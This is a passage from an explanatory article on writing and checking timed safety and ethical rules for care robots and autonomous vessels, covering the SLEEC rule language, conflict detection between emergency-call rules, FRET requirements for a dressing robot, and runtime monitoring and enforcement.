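There is no encounter now, but there is one at every reading from the next step until tₚ later. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) explains tₚ as the reaction time, so a vessel need not turn for an encounter that ends before anyone could respond. The three give-way rules have the same structure and differ mainly in their numbers, which account for much of the legal difference between overtaking and crossing.

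Suppose tₚ is 30 seconds and the vessel takes a reading every 10. If an encounter begins at 12:00:10 and continues, the condition is true at 12:00:00, but without a forecast nobody can confirm it before 12:00:30. A longer tₚ prevents more false alarms but uses up more of the time that was supposed to be ample. If the other vessel drifts out of the relevant sector for one reading in every three, the condition is never true and the duty never arises. The duty also never arises from an encounter already under way at the first reading. The interstate recordings had the same problem with cars cutting in.

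Reaction time sets a minimum, but how early other sailors want to see the turn depends more on how far ahead the vessel looks for a collision. *Staying on Spec* (2026) describes an encounter as one that poses a risk "in the near future", which also needs a number. Distances are vague too. *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (2020) points out that the regulations do not define the area to keep clear around another vessel, so different planners use different areas. Two ships can then each comply with their own formula while one is already late by the other's. A good way to test the numbers would be to have experienced officers label recorded encounters, as the resident labelled visits.

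Scores make the cutoff less abrupt here too. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* uses the marine formulas to derive separate measures for giving way, holding course and collision for each nearby vessel. The collision measure is the highest relative speed at impact. These measures let a planner distinguish a slight breach from a gross one, but they still depend on the numbers in the formulas.

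### Who should choose the number?

The wait after ringing matters most to the resident, but a programmer who types "30" sets its length without asking her, and she may never learn that anyone chose it. For example, *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) defines "timely" as 30 seconds for a dressing robot, based on one expert's laboratory experience. The three-second allowance in the German interstate rules did not come from the law either.

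But leaving the word vague does not give the decision back to the resident. The robot still arrives after some number of seconds, and if the limit is not in the formula, it is hidden in a discount factor, a planner's cost function or the training data. A good reason to write the limit in the formula is that she, or somebody acting for her, can then read and dispute it, but this leaves open who should choose it.

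One reply is to vary the time limit with the context, making it shorter after a fall and longer while the robot is carrying hot soup. This gives better limits, but the designer still picks both the limits and the list of contexts.

Fitting the limit to the resident's own labels gives her a say in what counts as prompt, but her labels depend on what she is used to. If she has spent years in a home where help took ten minutes to arrive, she may call a five-minute wait prompt, and the fitted limit would be too long because of past neglect.

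A law can prevent this by setting a public number that applies to everyone, as the Australian telecommunications code does by allowing 2 working days to acknowledge an email. But lawmakers often prefer a phrase like "in ample time" because a court can then judge each case on its facts. A robot has to act before any court rules, so somebody must supply a working number.

These replies work better together than alone. The law or the care provider can set an outer limit, and the resident can choose any x below it. The designer keeps x as an unknown in the formula and checks the robot at the strictest value anyone has asked for. A robot that always comes within 30 seconds also satisfies a limit of 60, so a resident who wants 30 and a carer who thinks 60 is enough don't need to agree on a number unless the robot can't meet the stricter limit. If the trip from the charger takes 45 seconds, for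 example, they would have to agree on a limit or move the charger, which may be easier.

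## How are sets of timed rules checked before and during use?

Rules with exact time limits can still clash, especially when several people wrote them. SLEEC ("social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural") is a language in which lawyers, ethicists and doctors can write rules that programs can check. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with ALMI, a home robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook and calls for help in an emergency.

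SLEEC has four main keywords:

- "when" names the event that triggers the rule.
- "within" sets a time limit for the response.
- "unless" gives an exception, which can replace the response with another one.
- "otherwise" gives a fallback if the time limit passes.

In SLEEC, N3 becomes "when Reminder then GiveMedicine within 10 minutes otherwise TellCarer within 5 minutes". The fallback's time limit starts when the first one runs out, as Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*. The rule therefore translates to G(reminder → (F[0, 10 min] medicine ∨ F[10 min, 15 min] tell)). This is the "or" formula from the section on missed deadlines, and it does not require the robot to give the medicine on time.

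### A fall, a refusal and a fire

Two of ALMI's rules concern emergency calls. The table shortens the names of the events.

| Rule | In SLEEC | As a formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R2 | when Alarm then Call within 2 minutes | G(alarm → F[0, 2 min] call) |
| R3, main part | when Fall then Call within 4 minutes | G((fall ∧ assent) → F[0, 4 min] call) |
| R3, exception | unless (not assent) then not Call within 4 minutes | G((fall ∧ ¬assent) → G[0, 4 min] ¬call) |

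R2 is the same norm as N1. In English, "not call within 4 minutes" could mean that the robot need not hurry, but in SLEEC it bans the call for four minutes.

The robot can satisfy each rule alone. It satisfies R2 by calling a minute after the alarm, and R3 by making no call for four minutes after a refusal. The rules are also satisfiable together, because both are true on a night with no falls or alarms. A program that only looks for some trace on which every rule is true would find nothing wrong.

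Suppose the person falls at 02:00 and refuses help, so the robot may not call until after 02:04.

| Alarm | Call due by | Can the robot keep both rules? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01:59 | 02:01 | Yes, if it calls before the fall |
| 02:01 | 02:03 | No |
| 02:02 | 02:04 | No |
| 02:03 | 02:05 | Yes, by calling after 02:04 |

The clash is unavoidable if the alarm comes at most two minutes after the refusal. (Calinescu and colleagues put it at three minutes, but that doesn't follow from a four-minute ban.)

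Their repair shortens the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds at 02:00:30, the robot can call between 02:01:00 and 02:02:30. However, the robot may have to wait up to a minute to call during a fire. The repair also relies on the robot reporting each fall only once. If the fall detector reports the person on the floor every 30 seconds and she keeps refusing, each report starts a new ban, so the robot can never call.

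A formula could instead lift the ban when there is a fire: G((fall ∧ ¬assent) → G[0, 4 min](call → O[0, 2 min] alarm)). Adding an "unless" to R3 would not do this, because SLEEC tests the exception when the rule is triggered, before the alarm sounds. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail that lets the smoke alarm override the ban while the robot is in use.

### Two ways to find faults

One method translates the rules into a timed process algebra, a notation for processes that run side by side and must perform shared events together. An event called "tock" marks each passing unit of time. Suppose the fall comes at minute 0 and the alarm at minute 1. At minute 3, R2's process blocks time from passing until the robot calls, while R3's process blocks the call. Neither can continue, and a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events, reports the deadlock. The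 method compares rules in pairs to find conflicts and redundancies.

The other method, from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), translates the whole rule set into first-order logic. A solver then searches for traces to answer specific questions.

| Fault | Question | Faulty if | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuous conflict | Can the rule's trigger occur while the robot keeps every rule? | No | "When A then B" and "when A then not B" |
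| Situational conflict | Can events lead to a point where triggering the rule makes a violation unavoidable? | Yes | An alarm one minute after a refusal |
| Redundancy | Can the robot break this rule while it keeps the others? | No | "Call within 5 minutes of an alarm" next to R2 |
| Insufficiency | Can a listed harm happen while the robot keeps every rule? | Yes | Someone who refused help lies on the floor all day |
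| Over-restrictiveness | Can the robot achieve a listed purpose while it keeps every rule? | No | A call within four minutes for an unconscious person |

In the last example, from ALMI, an unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 forbids the call she most needs. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot must be able to ask whether she is all right and recognise an answer.

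Feng, Marsso and colleagues give an example that shows why it helps to check the whole set:

- When A happens, do B within 5 hours.
- When B happens, do C within 5 hours.
- When A happens, do not do C within 10 hours.

The second and third rules conflict if B follows soon after A, and checking those two together can reveal this. The first rule forces the robot to do B, so only a check of all three shows that the robot cannot avoid the conflict.

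Redundancies should be repaired last, because if two rules make it impossible for A to happen without a violation, every other rule about A looks redundant. A redundant rule can still be useful. If the carer adds the plain rule "when Reminder then GiveMedicine within 10 minutes", the version of N3 with "otherwise" becomes redundant, because a robot that is always on time never needs the fallback. But deleting that version would remove the duty to tell her.

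Neither method takes into account what event names mean, so a checker finds no conflict between muting all notifications and sending the user a warning at the same moment. Feng, Marsso and colleagues use a large language model to suggest such relations between events, filter its answers for logical inconsistencies, and let people review the rest. GPT-4 correctly identified muting and warning as contradictory.

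### How people used the checkers

In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor, wrote 233 rules for several systems, and the satisfiability checker found 40 faults in them. The participants complained that the checker's reports listed too many irrelevant facts, so the researchers built a version that shows only the facts that the conflicting rules mention. In a second test, four people each repaired one conflict with the old reports and one with the new. All four were 23% to 60% faster with the new reports. The two conflicts came from different rule sets, and the new version also autocompletes what people type, so the reports may not explain the whole gain.

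Reports from the process algebra are even harder to read, since they are bare lists of events and tocks. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, used a language model to explain the reports and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology got 25 minutes for each set of four faulty rules. Each group fixed two of the four without the model and all four with it, which took one group 12.5 minutes and the other 25.

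These tests show that people can repair the faults a checker reports, but not whether the repaired rules are good. That depends on the harms and purposes people thought to list. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) addresses this earlier listing step by deriving SLEEC rules from a structured list of the system's goals.

### Requirements for a dressing robot

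Chakraborty and colleagues used a different language, FRETISH, a structured English that NASA's FRET tool translates into temporal logic. They started with 146 safety requirements for a robot that helps people dress and ended with 117 distinct formal ones. The work took 10 weeks and about 10 hours of discussion with an expert on the robot.

| Timing word | Requirements |
| --- | --- |
| immediately | 44 |
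| before | 38 |
| always | 15 |
| within | 10 |
| other or none | 10 |

Most of these requirements therefore need no clock. "Before" expresses order, and its formula has the same form as the achievement obligations in LTLf. For example, the dressing must be correct before the robot declares the task complete, which FRET translates to (correct R ¬complete). "Immediately" means at the same step as the trigger, so a robot that takes a reading every second can react up to a second late and still comply.

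Writing the requirements formally revealed that some sentences contained several duties and that some duties appeared twice under different hazards. One requirement required the robot to listen for the user's voice while talking, and another required it to stop talking when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers only the second.

FRET also checks whether any robot could satisfy all the requirements, whatever happens around it. It found a conflict between two requirements for spoken commands. If a command is ambiguous, the robot must confirm it immediately. If a command is incomplete, the robot must use another channel, such as gestures, before confirming. The robot cannot meet both requirements when a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, because it would have to confirm immediately and also use another channel first.

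The proposed repair requires the robot to use several channels before it confirms an ambiguous command. Chakraborty and colleagues reran the check but do not report the result. The repair also removes the duty to confirm, because a robot that never confirms satisfies a "before" requirement. On other groups of requirements, the checker ran out of time, crashed once, and found that the requirements did not fully specify the robot's starting state.

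### From the rules to the robot

Even if a robot's rules are consistent, a badly designed program can make it break them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a tool that compares a model of the program with the SLEEC rules. In their example, an engineer lets ALMI finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The tool finds a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons the task after three minutes and calls two minutes later, so it misses R3's four-minute limit.

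Researchers did this kind of check on home robots before SLEEC existed. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues (2014) studied the Care-O-bot, a robot butler in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Its database held 31 default behaviours, each with a priority and a flag for whether other behaviours could interrupt it. They translated these by hand into a model with 130,593 reachable states and checked seven properties with the NuSMV model checker.

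The first property was that if the fridge door is open and the robot has not yet alerted the user, it will eventually go to the living room and say so. NuSMV found this false in 11.1 seconds, because the doorbell has a higher priority and the robot may answer the door instead. The second property added the condition that the robot had already selected the fridge alert, which nothing can interrupt, and NuSMV found it true in 12.3 seconds. The priorities also let an open fridge interrupt the robot's five o'clock medicine reminder.

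These checks used the real robot's rules but ran on the model, which leaves out delays of 60 seconds or less. They therefore cannot show whether the alert waits until the door has been open for more than 30 seconds, as it does on the real robot. The properties also use "eventually", so they set no deadline.

The result of a check depends heavily on which changes in the environment the model allows. In an earlier model, the doorbell never rang and only one person's choices varied. When Dixon and colleagues let the sensors change at any time, they could not prove any of the properties that had held in that model. Webster, Dixon and colleagues later checked a model of the same robot's planner and its environment in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2016).

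### Three verdicts during use

While the robot is working, a monitor sees only the trace so far. It can therefore give one of three verdicts on a formula:

- Satisfied: every possible continuation of the trace makes the formula true.
- Violated: no possible continuation makes it true.
- Undecided: some continuations make it true and others make it false.

On the home-care log, the duty F[0, 2 min] call is undecided from the alarm at 02:00:00 until the call at 02:01:30, which satisfies it. The whole norm, G(alarm → F[0, 2 min] call), remains undecided because the robot might miss a call after a later alarm. A monitor of an endless "always" norm like this one can report a violation but never a final success, so a useful display would also show each duty separately.

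A monitor detects a clash sooner if it checks the rules together, as with the family's ban on phone calls in the planning section. Suppose ALMI's user falls and refuses help at 02:00, the alarm sounds at 02:01, and the robot does not call.

| Time | R2 | R3 | R2 and R3 together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 02:00 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 02:01 | Undecided | Undecided | Violated |
| After 02:03 | Violated | Undecided | Violated |

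The earlier warning takes more computation than tracking each rule separately, because the monitor has to check whether the remaining duties can all be met together.

### Changing what the robot does

Runtime enforcement goes further than monitoring because it changes the robot's actions. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer for SLEEC rules. It reads current conditions from the robot's sensors, works out which rules apply, and sends the required actions to the robot, which performs them instead of its planned actions. An action mask can only remove options, whereas this enforcer can also add actions. People can change the rules without changing the rest of the robot's program.

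Their example is a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. It has nine rules. Four experts reviewed the rules, but all of them were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC, so no nurse or patient had a say at that stage. One rule applies when a patient isn't ready at mealtime:

1. Remind the patient to eat.
2. Unless the patient is asleep: wake them gently within 5 minutes, otherwise alert the nurse.
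3. Unless the patient is in REM sleep: let them sleep and inform the nurse.
4. Unless the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar): alert the nurse.

The enforcer reaches an exception only if all the earlier ones are true, so a patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia gets only a reminder. Under Calinescu and colleagues' definition of SLEEC, the last true exception applies, so the robot would alert the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately use their reading in a similar rule about exercise, where it stops the robot from interrupting a session too early. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program. Still, a nurse who wrote the mealtime rule could easily expect the last true exception to apply.

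The researchers tested the enforcer on 750 random combinations of conditions, and it chose the expected actions every time. The expected actions came from the same reading of "unless", so the tests could not reveal this problem. A small wheeled robot supplied simulated conditions and received the commands, while the enforcer ran on a separate computer. The delay between a change in conditions and the command averaged 76 milliseconds and reached at most 104. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that delay. In further tests with up to 60 rules, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it averaged only about 15 milliseconds for a rule set as large as the biggest published one they considered.

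A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters for a two-minute deadline. However, each test covered conditions at a single moment, so the tests did not check whether the robot acted before a deadline. They also could not produce a clash like the one between R2 and R3, which depends on events at least a minute apart. De Sanctis and colleagues ran one rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, which showed a patient the next exercise and asked how to proceed. That prototype does not yet implement time limits.
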